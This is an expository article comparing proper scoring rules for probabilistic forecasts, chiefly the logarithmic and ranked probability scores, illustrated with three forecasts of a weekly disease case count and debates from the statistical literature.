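# Choosing among proper scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts: the logarithmic, ranked probability and Dawid-Sebastiani scores

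## Probabilistic forecasts and proper scoring rules

A probabilistic forecast is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of a future event. Weather services, central banks and epidemiologists all issue such forecasts. A scoring rule is a function that takes a forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number, so that people can compare forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the subject to meteorology, where Brier in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest. Statisticians call such rules proper. There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and well-known forecasting sites use different ones. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

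Three proper scores are commonly used for forecasts of a number, such as a count of cases. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome. The ranked probability score adds up, over every threshold, the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome would be at or below that threshold. The Dawid-Sebastiani score depends on the forecast only through its mean and variance. All three are penalties, so lower is better. Some papers, including the standard reference by Gneiting and Raftery (2005), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign and treat scores as rewards, so anyone comparing results across papers has to convert them first.

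### Three forecasts of a weekly case count

Suppose a health office wants to know how many cases of a disease its district will report next week. A point forecast is a single number, such as 5. A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for each possible number of cases (0, 1, 2 and so on). Here are three probabilistic forecasts that a forecaster might submit.

- Forecast A is a Poisson distribution with mean 5, the textbook model for events that occur independently of one another: P(k) = e^(−5) · 5^k / k!. Its variance is also 5.
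- Forecast B is a negative binomial distribution with mean 5 and variance 10, a common choice for diseases whose counts swing more than a Poisson model allows: P(k) = C(k+4, 4) / 2^(k+5), where C(k+4, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 things from k+4.
- Forecast C puts probability one half on 0 and one half on 10, as someone might who thinks that an outbreak of ten cases either happens or does not. Its variance is 25.

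| Cases next week | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 12.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 50% |
| 15 | 0.016% | 0.37% | 0% |
| anywhere from 2 to 8 | 89% | 76% | 0% |

All three forecasts have a mean of 5, so an office that keeps only the mean cannot tell them apart. If 9 cases come in, each forecaster has missed by 4. But the probability of 10 or more cases is about 3% under A, 9% under B and 50% under C, and an office deciding whether to hold beds free would act on that difference.

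The same thing happens with real data. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) uses several statistical models to forecast weekly counts of influenza-like illness in Switzerland one week ahead, for 213 weeks. The point forecasts of a standard time series model had a lower root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared miss) than those of a model built for negative binomial counts, with 2,287 cases against 2,450. But the count model had a slightly better mean logarithmic score for the full distributions, with 7.71 against 7.73, and a better Dawid-Sebastiani score, with 13.59 against 13.78.

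A point forecast is easy to judge by subtracting it from the outcome, because both are numbers. A probabilistic forecast is harder to judge because, as Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, a distribution and a single observed count are different kinds of thing. If the forecast gave 5 cases a probability of 17.5% and 5 cases come in, the office cannot tell from that count whether 17.5% was the right probability. Ideally, the office would compare the forecast with the distribution that generated the count, but nobody observes that distribution, only the one count drawn from it.

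### Calibration and sharpness

Looking at many forecasts together is one way around the difficulty. Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the office receives forecast A every week for two years. If the count falls between 2 and 8 in about 89 of every 100 weeks, A is calibrated for that range. If it does so in only 76, A is overconfident, and B would have fitted better.

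Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes. A is sharper than B. Sharpness alone does not make a forecast good, since a forecaster who puts 100% on a single count every week is perfectly sharp but nearly always wrong. Gneiting and colleagues describe the aim as maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ, which can be thought of as the current state of the weather, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast the exact distribution of the outcome. A climatological forecaster ignored μ and always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both were calibrated, with 90%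 intervals that contained the outcome 90.0% of the time for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological forecaster. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

A third forecaster in the simulation, based on an example by Hamill, picked one of three faulty distributions at random in every round. One had a mean half a unit too high, one had a mean half a unit too low, and one had a variance of 1.69 when the true variance was 1. Although every forecast was wrong, the 90% intervals contained the outcome 89.5% of the time and the 50% intervals 50.9% of the time, because the faults offset one another over the long run. Checking only the coverage of the intervals would not have revealed the faults.

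### Scoring rules and the mean score

A scoring rule puts calibration and sharpness into one number. Write S(F, y) for the penalty when the forecast was F and the outcome was y. A single penalty says little, since a good forecast can meet an unlucky week, so evaluators average over n forecasts:

mean score = [S(F₁, y₁) + S(F₂, y₂) + … + S(Fₙ, yₙ)] / n

Forecasters with lower mean scores rank higher. In the simulation, the mean logarithmic score was 1.41 for the ideal forecaster, 1.52 for Hamill's forecaster and 1.75 for the climatological forecaster, so the three differed in mean score even though they could not be distinguished by interval coverage.

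The comparison is fair only if both forecasters forecast the same weeks. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix up the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the task. A model scored on quiet summer weeks will usually have a better mean score than one scored at the height of an influenza season, regardless of which model is better.

### Why a score has to be proper

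It is easy to invent a scoring rule that looks reasonable but does harm. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p that the district will report more than five cases next week, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The absolute score is |p − y|, so a forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it does not.

Now suppose the forecaster really believes 70%. The expected penalty for reporting p is

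0.7 · (1 − p) + 0.3 · p = 0.7 − 0.4p,

which falls steadily as p rises. The honest report costs 0.42 in expectation and a report of 100% costs 0.30. So the forecaster does best by claiming a certainty that nobody has. The figure of 70% is not special, either. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, show that the best report under the absolute score is 100% for any belief of one half or more and 0% for any belief below that. The rule has a respectable air all the same, and it circulates in machine learning as the mean absolute error of a classifier's probabilities. Held and Meyer advise against using it.

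The Brier score replaces the distance by its square, (p − y)². With the same belief the expected penalties are these:

| Reported probability | Absolute score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% (the belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score the honest report is the cheapest. This holds for every belief q, since a little algebra turns the expected penalty into

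q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q.

The general definition follows the same pattern. Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty of forecast F when the outcome follows the distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

that is, if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. One can read G in two ways. If G is what the forecaster believes, propriety means that hedging and exaggeration never pay. If G is the distribution that really generates the outcomes, propriety means that a forecaster who knows it cannot lose in the long run to anyone who does not.

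The squared error of the forecast mean, (mean of F − y)², is proper but not strictly proper. The true distribution minimises the expected score, but so does any other forecast with the same mean. If forecast A were the truth, B and C would have the same expected squared error as A, which is 5, because all three share the mean. A proper score never ranks a wrong forecast ahead of the truth in expectation, but if it is not strictly proper, it can give both the same expected score.

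Improper rules can also misrank forecasters when no one is trying to game them. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests five artificial forecasters who predict the time until an event. Three state correct distributions given what they know, and each knows more than the last. The other two know as much as the best-informed of these three but misstate it, one pessimistically and one optimistically. The best-informed correct forecaster should come first, and did under both the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score, the version of the ranked probability score for continuous quantities. Under the linear score, an improper rule whose penalty is minus the probability density at the outcome, the pessimist came first.

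### What propriety leaves open

The divergence of a forecast F from the true distribution G is the expected penalty of F minus that of G, S(F, G) − S(G, G). For a proper score it is never negative, and for a strictly proper one it is zero only if F and G are the same. For the Brier score it is (p − q)² above, the squared difference between the reported and the true probability. Over many weeks, ranking forecasters by mean score amounts to ranking them by average divergence, because the expected penalty of the truth is the same for all of them.

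Each proper score has its own divergence, which is zero when the forecast is the true distribution. Which of two wrong forecasts is further from the truth can depend on the score.

For example, suppose the true probability of ten or more cases is 10% every week. One forecaster always gives a probability of 1% and another always gives 22%.

| Forecast probability | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
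|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 22% | 0.104 | 0.375 |

Both scores rank the true probability first. The Brier score ranks the 1% forecast second, because it is off by 9 percentage points and the 22% forecast is off by 12. The logarithmic score ranks the 22% forecast second, because it is off by a factor of a little over two and the 1% forecast is off by a factor of ten. Collecting more weeks of data does not resolve the disagreement, since the mean scores only converge to the figures in the table. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) gives a similar example with normal distributions and concludes that, without some further measure of quality, nobody can say definitively which of two imperfect forecasts is better.

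All proper scores rank two forecasters the same way in the long run if one has all the information the other has and more, both use correct models for the information they have, and neither model contains estimation error (Patton, 2019, *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*). The ideal and climatological forecasters in the simulation meet these conditions, because one knows μ, the other knows nothing about it, and each states the right distribution given that knowledge. If any condition fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

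Patton thinks such dependence is the norm in realistic settings, and this seems right for case counts. Modellers fit their models to a few past seasons and simplify how a disease spreads, and one team may have hospital data while another has laboratory reports.

At most one of A, B and C can be the true distribution of next week's count. If one is, no proper score will rank either of the others ahead of it in expectation, but the order of the other two may still depend on the score. If none of them is, which is more likely, even which one ranks first may depend on the score.

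## The logarithmic score: only the probability given to the outcome counts

In symbols, the logarithmic score (log score for short) is:

LogS(F, y) = −ln f(y)

Here f(y) is the probability that forecast F gave to the outcome y or, for a continuous quantity such as temperature, the probability density at y. A forecast that gave the outcome 100% scores 0, and smaller probabilities score higher. Nothing else in the forecast affects the score. For the three forecasts of a weekly case count (A is Poisson, B is negative binomial, and C puts one half each on 0 and 10), the scores are:

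| Cases next week | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.47 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.74 | 2.10 | infinite |
| 10 | 4.01 | 3.49 | 0.69 |
| 15 | 8.76 | 5.60 | infinite |

A scores best if 5 cases occur, B if 15 occur, and C if 0 or 10 occur. C's score is infinite at every other count because it assigns those counts zero probability.

### Information, likelihood and betting

The logarithmic score goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested a method for getting people to estimate probabilities accurately in *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992) and mentioned a connection with information theory. Waghmare and Ziegel note that meteorologists call the score the ignorance score.

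McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* explains the connection with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and a player who has no idea which it is gives each number a probability of 1/1,024. Ten yes-or-no questions will find the number if each one halves the candidates. With logarithms to base 2, the player's score before any question is also 10, measured in bits. One bit equals 0.69 on the natural scale. So the score measures how much the forecaster still had to learn from the outcome. When 10 cases come in, Forecast C scores one bit, the information in a single coin toss.

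The score also has a close link to likelihood, the probability that a model gave to the data. Probabilities for successive weeks multiply, so their logarithms add. If forecasters issue each forecast knowing the earlier counts, a forecaster's total log score over a season is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the whole sequence. The gap between two totals is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. In Held and Meyer's Swiss influenza data, the count model led the time series model by 0.02 a week, which looks like nothing. Over 213 weeks it adds up to about 4.3, so the count model gave the observed sequence a probability roughly 70 times higher. (The published means are rounded, and the factor could be anywhere from 8 to 600.)

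The total log score is also the same whether an evaluator scores a question whole or in parts, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. McCutcheon compares two forecasts of rain in New York and Tokyo, both of which treat the cities as independent. The first gives 1/2 to each city, and the second gives 1/3 to New York and 4/5 to Tokyo. It rains in both. If the evaluator adds up a Brier score for each city, the second forecast does better, with 0.48 against 0.50 (lower is better). If the evaluator scores the four combinations of rain and no rain as one question, summing the squared errors over all four, the first does better, with 0.75 against 0.84. The log scores are 1.39 for the first forecast and 1.32 for the second either way.

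The divergence of the log score has a name of its own. Let g(k) be the true probability of k cases. Subtracting the expected score of the truth from that of the forecast gives

D = Σ g(k) · ln[g(k) / f(k)],

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. With x = f(k)/g(k), this gives D ≥ Σ [g(k) − f(k)], and that sum, taken over the counts that can really occur, is at least 0. Equality needs f(k) = g(k) throughout, so the log score is strictly proper.

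The divergence is not symmetric. The expected penalty is 0.094 a week for forecasting B when A is the truth, and 0.146 for forecasting A when B is the truth. A is the narrower distribution, so being too narrow brings the larger penalty here.

Gneiting and Raftery mention that one can also read the score as a gambling return. Suppose a bookmaker believes B and pays 1/b(k) euros for each euro staked on k cases, where b(k) is B's probability. A gambler who believes A expects to do best in the long run if she splits her money in proportion to A's probabilities a(k). If k cases occur, her capital changes by the factor a(k)/b(k), and the logarithm of that factor is the bookmaker's log score minus hers. She gains 43% in a week with 5 cases and loses 41% in a week with 10. If A is right, her capital grows by about 10% a week in the long run, since e^0.094 is about 1.10. A gambler who believes C stakes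 everything on 0 and 10, and goes bankrupt in the first week with any other count.

The density of a continuous quantity depends on the unit of measurement, but changing the unit shifts every forecaster's logarithmic score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Hailiang Du shows in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that this holds for any smooth transformation, such as taking the logarithm of the quantity, whereas the ranking can change under other proper scores.

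When the score uses densities but the outcomes can take only certain values, a forecaster can get a lower, and so better, score without knowing anything more, by putting tall, narrow spikes of density on those values. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a prediction challenge presented at Southampton in April 2005. Evaluators can avoid it by scoring the probabilities of the permitted values.

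### Why a proper local score has to be logarithmic

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The classic argument for locality comes from Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), a paper on the design of experiments. Scientists seldom know what their results will be worth, so they might choose the experiment from which they expect the most information. Bernardo showed that this amounts to maximising expected utility under a reasonable constraint on the utility function. Gneiting and Raftery cite his view that one should judge a scientist's conclusions only by how much probability they placed very close to the truth. He then proved that, under regularity conditions, every proper local score is the log score, up to a constant factor and a term that does not depend on the forecast.

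The proof for three outcomes is short. Let the true probabilities be g₁, g₂ and g₃, and let the forecaster report f₁, f₂ and f₃, which must sum to one. The penalty is s(f₁) if outcome 1 occurs, s(f₂) if outcome 2 occurs, and so on. The expected penalty is

g₁ · s(f₁) + g₂ · s(f₂) + g₃ · s(f₃).

Now move a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected penalty changes by ε · [g₁ · s′(f₁) − g₂ · s′(f₂)], where s′ is the slope of s. At the best report the bracket must be zero, or else a small shift one way or the other would lower the penalty. Propriety requires the best report to be the honest one, with f equal to g. Hence

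g₁ · s′(g₁) = g₂ · s′(g₂).

This has to hold whatever the truth is. The third outcome takes up the remaining probability, so g₁ and g₂ can be any two positive numbers that sum to less than one, and x · s′(x) must have the same value at both. Two numbers like 0.6 and 0.7 cannot occur together, but each can occur together with 0.1, so the value at 0.6 equals the value at 0.1, which equals the value at 0.7. Therefore x · s′(x) is a constant. Call it −k. Then s′(x) = −k/x, and

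s(x) = −k · ln x + a constant.

The penalty should fall as the probability rises, so k is positive, and that leaves the log score.

The argument fails with only two outcomes, because g₂ is always 1 − g₁ and the condition only requires x · s′(x) to have the same value at x and 1 − x. The Brier score satisfies this, since its penalty is (1 − x)² when the outcome had probability x, which makes x · s′(x) equal to −2x(1 − x). For yes-or-no events, the probability given to the outcome determines the whole forecast.

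With three outcomes, the same penalty (1 − x)² is not proper. A forecaster who believes the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20% has an expected penalty of 0.400 from reporting them, but 0.387 from reporting 61%, 36% and 3%. The Brier score for several categories avoids this by also adding the squared probabilities of the outcomes that did not happen, so it is not local.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved a version of the theorem in 1966, assuming that s is differentiable. McCutcheon shows that it is enough for s to be strictly decreasing. The log score is the only proper score that is local in the strict sense, but wider definitions of "local" admit others. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) lets a score also depend on the probabilities of outcomes that count as neighbours of the one that occurred, with the log score as the simplest case. For continuous quantities,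 *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) lets a score also depend on the derivatives of the density at the outcome, which admits scores such as the Hyvärinen score.

### Should anything else in the forecast matter?

The theorem settles which score to use if one accepts locality, but it doesn't show that one should. McCutcheon supports locality with an example. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of unknown bias. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 70%. Amy thinks the die would land six with probability one third, and Beatrice thinks one half. The coin lands heads, so the die is not rolled. Over the three outcomes (heads, tails and six, tails and no six), Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Beatrice does better only because of her forecast for the die. Both have a log score of 0.36.

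A score that is not local can also rank a forecast ahead of one that gave the outcome more probability. Suppose one forecaster gives 50% to sun, 50% to cloud and nothing to rain, and another gives 45% to sun and 27.5% to each of the others. If the sun shines, their Brier scores are 0.50 and 0.45. Lower is better, so the second forecaster scores better despite giving sun less probability. Du calls a score "implausible" if such reversals are possible however many times more probability the losing forecast gave to the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score and the other non-local scores he examines all have this property. Maynard, Suckling and Smith (2012), in *Skill Scores for Probabilistic Climate and Weather Prediction*, similarly object that non-local scores tend to reward a forecast for having a particular shape. They allow exceptions, for instance when the forecaster has to use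 distributions of a constrained form.

Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's position "subject to debate" and point out that atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. Which position is more convincing depends on whether the outcomes have an order. Amy's complaint is hard to answer for heads, sixes and other unordered categories, but it is less persuasive for case counts. If 10 cases come in, a forecaster who was certain of 9 and a forecaster who was certain of 900 both get an infinite log score, although the first forecast would have been much more useful to a health office. A distance-sensitive score such as the ranked probability score gives the forecast of 9 a much better score.

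### Probabilities near zero

Since ln(x/10) = ln x − 2.30, each tenfold cut in the probability given to what happened adds 2.30 to the log score. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event cannot exceed 1, and it is already 0.81 when an event given a 10% probability happens.

| Probability given to an event that then happened | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.980 |
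| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.998 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.9998 |
| 0 | infinite | 1 |

The penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the outcome shrinks, but it grows slowly. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of one in a trillion scores 27.6, which raises the average over 100 weeks by 0.28. If the probability is exactly zero, the penalty is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average, however good the other 99 weeks were. Forecast C could score 0.69 every week for a year in which each week had either 0 or 10 cases, and then rank below any forecast with a finite score after a single week with 5 cases.

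The effect on expected scores is easiest to see with a yes-or-no event, such as an outbreak next week. Let q be the true probability and p the forecast. The divergence is

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

If the true probability is 1% and the forecast is 0.01%, the first term is 0.01 × ln 100 = 0.046 and the second is −0.010, so the divergence is about 0.036. If the true probability is 50% and the forecast is 49.01%, the absolute error is the same, 0.0099, but the divergence is about 0.0002, some 185 times smaller. The Brier divergence, (p − q)², is about 0.0001 in both cases.

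*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives part of the explanation. For a small error, the expected penalty is approximately half the squared error times a factor that depends on the score. For the Brier score the factor is always 2. For the log score it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a truth of 50% and 101 at a truth of 1%. With a factor of 101, the penalty for the error at 1% would be about 0.005. The actual penalty is seven times higher because a forecast of 0.01% is a large error relative to a truth of 1%, and the factor keeps rising as the probability falls below 1%.

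### The decisions behind the penalty

The factor can change a decision. For example, a hospital might be able to keep beds free for a week at a cost of 1, or do nothing and lose 500 if an outbreak comes. It should keep the beds free whenever the probability of an outbreak is above its cost-loss ratio c, which is 1/500, or 0.2%. If the true probability is 1%, doing nothing costs 5 a week on average. A forecast of 0.01% would lead the hospital to do nothing, and it would lose 4 a week more on average than if it kept the beds free.

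The forecast of 0.01% misleads every user whose ratio lies between 0.01% and 1%, and nobody else. Measured in units of the loss, a user with ratio c loses q − c on average. A proper score for yes-or-no events adds up these losses over all possible users, with a weight w(c) for each ratio:

divergence = ∫ (q − c) · w(c) dc, from c = p to c = q (when p is below q).

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) lists the weights as 2 for the Brier score, whatever the ratio c, and 1/(c(1 − c)) for the log score. Under the log score, the hospital above therefore has a weight of about 500, compared with 4 for a user with a ratio of 50%.

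The same weights produce the infinite penalty. Suppose the forecast was p and the event happened. Every user with a ratio c above p went unprotected and lost 1 instead of paying c for protection, an excess loss of 1 − c. The weighted sum of these excess losses is ∫ (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ dc/c from p to 1, which is −ln p. With a forecast of zero, no user buys protection, however cheap it is, so the integral starts at 0 and is infinite.

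*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) describes the log score's weighting as uniform on the log-odds scale. Decisions with ratios between 0.1% and 1% therefore count about as much as those between 1% and 10%, which suits cheap precautions against disasters but suits other users less well. Assel and colleagues had objected in 2017 that even the Brier score averages over ratios that no clinician would consider plausible. The objection applies more strongly to the log score, which gives more weight to extreme ratios. In reply, Flores and colleagues built versions of both scores that average only over a chosen range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy decision.

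### Which of two wrong forecasts comes out ahead

The log score penalizes low probabilities so heavily that it can rank two forecasts differently even when they are equally far from the true probability. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) compares two such forecasts of a yes-or-no event, one too high and the other too low by the same amount. Unless the true probability is 50%, the log score always ranks the less confident forecast first, meaning the one with higher entropy (a measure of uncertainty). The Brier score rates them equally. The spherical score, a proper score that divides the probability given to the outcome by the square root of the sum of all the squared probabilities, ranks the more confident one first.

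For example, if the true probability of an outbreak is 10%, a forecast of 5% has a divergence of 0.021 under the log score and a forecast of 15% has a divergence of 0.011. Machete also shows that the more confident forecast can score worse even when it is somewhat closer to the truth. A forecast of 6% is off by 4 percentage points but has a divergence of 0.012, so it ranks behind the forecast of 15%, which is off by 5. A forecast of 7% ranks ahead of the 15% forecast.

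The log score does not always rank the vaguer forecast first. If both forecasts err on the same side, it ranks the one nearer the truth first. For continuous quantities, Machete's result requires conditions on the shape of the errors. If the true density is symmetric and the errors are equal and opposite on its two sides, the log score also ranks the forecasts equally.

Machete concludes that choosing a score means choosing which errors one would rather make. For droughts in the United Kingdom he recommends the log score, because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short of water. For inflation he recommends the spherical score, because overstating the chance of extreme inflation could start a rush to buy.

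In earthquake forecasting, the Brier and log scores can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) consider an event with a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to an estimate for an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila in the days before the one that struck there. Under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats every forecast above 0.2%. Under the log score, a forecast of zero has an infinite divergence from the true probability, while a forecast of 0.3% has a divergence of only 0.0009. Serafini and colleagues think the log score may be the right choice where forecasts trigger alarms and overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous.

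### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten drew the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), which McCutcheon quotes and answers at length, he argued against the log score despite its link to likelihood. One of his objections was that it is not symmetric. If one of two theories is true and nobody knows which, Selten thought it only fair that the false one should lose by the same amount in either case. The log score breaks this rule, giving forecasts A and B divergences of 0.094 and 0.146, while the Brier score satisfies it. McCutcheon answers that the Brier score can treat equal errors unequally when events are scored together. Suppose two forecasters make errors of equal Brier divergence about two independent events. If each then adds a perfectly correct forecast of the other event and the evaluator scores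 both events together, their divergences can become unequal. Under the log score, adding a perfectly correct forecast leaves the divergence unchanged.

Selten's more famous complaint is that the log score is hypersensitive, meaning that two distributions can be arbitrarily close, in the ordinary distance between their probabilities, while the expected penalty for reporting one when the other is true is arbitrarily large. Under the log score, he said, wrongly giving a very improbable event a probability of zero is "an unforgivable sin". He also said that theories rarely offer good reasons for a probability of 10⁻⁵ over one of 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference can decide which theory wins.

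McCutcheon replies that the expected penalty is tiny unless the forecast is absurd. Suppose a coin has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ of landing neither heads nor tails. Forecasting 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 0.0001 to the expected penalty per toss, and forecasting 10⁻⁵⁰ adds about 0.001. A large expected penalty requires something like a probability with a billion zeros after the decimal point, which adds about 23,000. Forecasters do have good reasons for the exact value of a small probability when it comes from multiplying ordinary ones, as with the full set of results in a knockout tournament.

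This addresses the formal definition better than it addresses Selten's worry about comparing theories. The expected score difference is small because the rare event seldom happens, but when it does, the theory that gave it probability 10⁻¹⁰ scores 11.5 worse than the theory that gave it 10⁻⁵. Over the 213 weeks of the Swiss influenza comparison, one such week would shift the mean score by 0.054, more than twice the gap between the two models.

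Defenders of the log score have a stronger case when the forecast is exactly zero. A forecast of zero means that the event cannot happen, so the event refutes it, whereas it would not refute a forecast of one in a million. McCutcheon adds that someone who really believed the zero would bet against the event at any odds, and go on losing. Machete notes that Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating probabilities from counts, also discourages giving zero to anything possible. Even so, Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who proved the theorem in the log score's favour, asked how a teacher could give a student a score of minus infinity. Some zeros also don't express a belief, as when a forecaster runs 1,000 simulated seasons and none of them contains the count that occurs.

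## The ranked probability score: credit for probability placed near the outcome

The logarithmic score ignores where a forecast put the rest of its probability. The ranked probability score (RPS) takes this into account by turning a forecast of a number into a series of yes-or-no forecasts. For every threshold k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a forecast of next week's case count implies a probability F(k) that the count will be at or below k. The RPS adds up the Brier scores of all these yes-or-no forecasts:

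RPS(F, y) = Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the outcome y is at or below k, and 0 if it is not. Forecast A, the Poisson distribution with mean 5, gives a 44% probability to 4 cases or fewer and 62% to 5 or fewer. If 5 cases come in, threshold 4 adds 0.44² = 0.19, because the count was not at or below 4, and threshold 5 adds (1 − 0.62)² = 0.15. Thresholds further away add less, and the total is 0.51. The three forecasts score as follows:

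| Cases next week | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 3.27 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.60 | 2.50 |
| 15 | 8.75 | 8.30 | 7.50 |

For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) replaces the sum with an integral over all thresholds. The two scores are equal for whole-number outcomes because F is constant between consecutive whole numbers.

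### Distances instead of thresholds

There is another way to write the score. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast, and let E stand for the average over such draws. Then

RPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

which is the mean distance from the forecast to the outcome, minus half the mean distance between two draws from the forecast.

The distance between two whole numbers is the number of thresholds that separate them. For example, thresholds 3 and 4 separate 3 from 5. If the outcome is above k, a draw from the forecast lands on the other side of k with probability F(k), and the Brier score at k is F(k)² = F(k) − F(k)[1 − F(k)]. If the outcome is at or below k, that probability is 1 − F(k), and the Brier score is [1 − F(k)]² = [1 − F(k)] − F(k)[1 − F(k)]. In both cases, the Brier score is the probability that k separates the draw from the outcome, minus F(k)[1 − F(k)].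 Two independent draws land on opposite sides of k with probability 2F(k)[1 − F(k)], so the subtracted term is half that probability. Summing over all thresholds gives the formula.

Forecast C puts probability one half on 0 and one half on 10. If 5 cases are reported, both values are 5 away from the outcome. Two independent draws from C are equally likely to be 0 or 10 apart, so they are 5 apart on average. The score subtracts half of that average from the distance to the outcome, giving 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

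The subtraction makes the score proper. Suppose A is the true distribution. If the penalty were only the mean distance to the outcome, forecasting A would give an average penalty of 2.49, while a certain forecast of 5 cases would give only 1.75. Subtracting half the mean distance between two draws from the forecast lowers A's average penalty to 1.25. The certain forecast still has a penalty of 1.75, because two draws from it are always equal.

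For the same reason, the RPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so point forecasts and probabilistic forecasts can be compared directly, as Gneiting and Raftery point out. The score is in the units of the data, here a number of cases or a fraction of one. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026) note this for earthquake counts in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*. In the example above, a health office that used A instead of the single number 5 would lower its weekly RPS by half a case.

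Gneiting and Raftery also give a formula for normal distributions. With mean μ, standard deviation σ and z = (y − μ)/σ, the penalty is

CRPS = σ · [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A temperature forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C scores 0.47 °C if the temperature turns out to be 20 °C, 1.20 °C if it is 22 °C and 4.87 °C if it is 26 °C. Far from the mean, the score is close to the absolute error minus 0.56σ.

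The divergence follows from the Brier score. At each threshold the expected extra penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the true one, so for a true distribution G the total is

Σ [F(k) − G(k)]².

This divergence is zero only if the two cumulative distributions agree at every threshold, so the score is strictly proper for distributions with finite means. The divergence is also symmetric, unlike that of the log score. Forecasting B when A is the truth worsens the expected score by 0.046 cases a week, and so does forecasting A when B is the truth. Forecasting C when A is the truth worsens it by 1.28 cases a week.

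### From Epstein's note to the continuous score

Edward Epstein introduced the RPS to meteorology in 1969 in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*. He based it on utility theory, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014). Like the Brier score, the RPS weights users equally whatever their cost-loss ratio, and it does so at every threshold. A clinic that needs extra staff above 3 cases therefore counts as much as one that needs them above 12.

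Allan Murphy showed in 1969 that the score is strictly proper. In 1970 he compared it with the Brier score and recommended using it, at least alongside the Brier score, when the outcomes are ordered. Staël von Holstein proposed a family of distance-sensitive scores, also in 1970, and Matheson and Winkler extended the idea to continuous quantities in 1976.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was awkward to use at first because evaluators had to compute its integral numerically. Gneiting and Raftery used the distance formula to derive exact expressions for some distributions. Weather services had also begun to run their models many times from slightly different starting points and needed a way to score the resulting sets of forecasts. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call the CRPS the most commonly used scoring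 rule for forecasts of real-valued outcomes.

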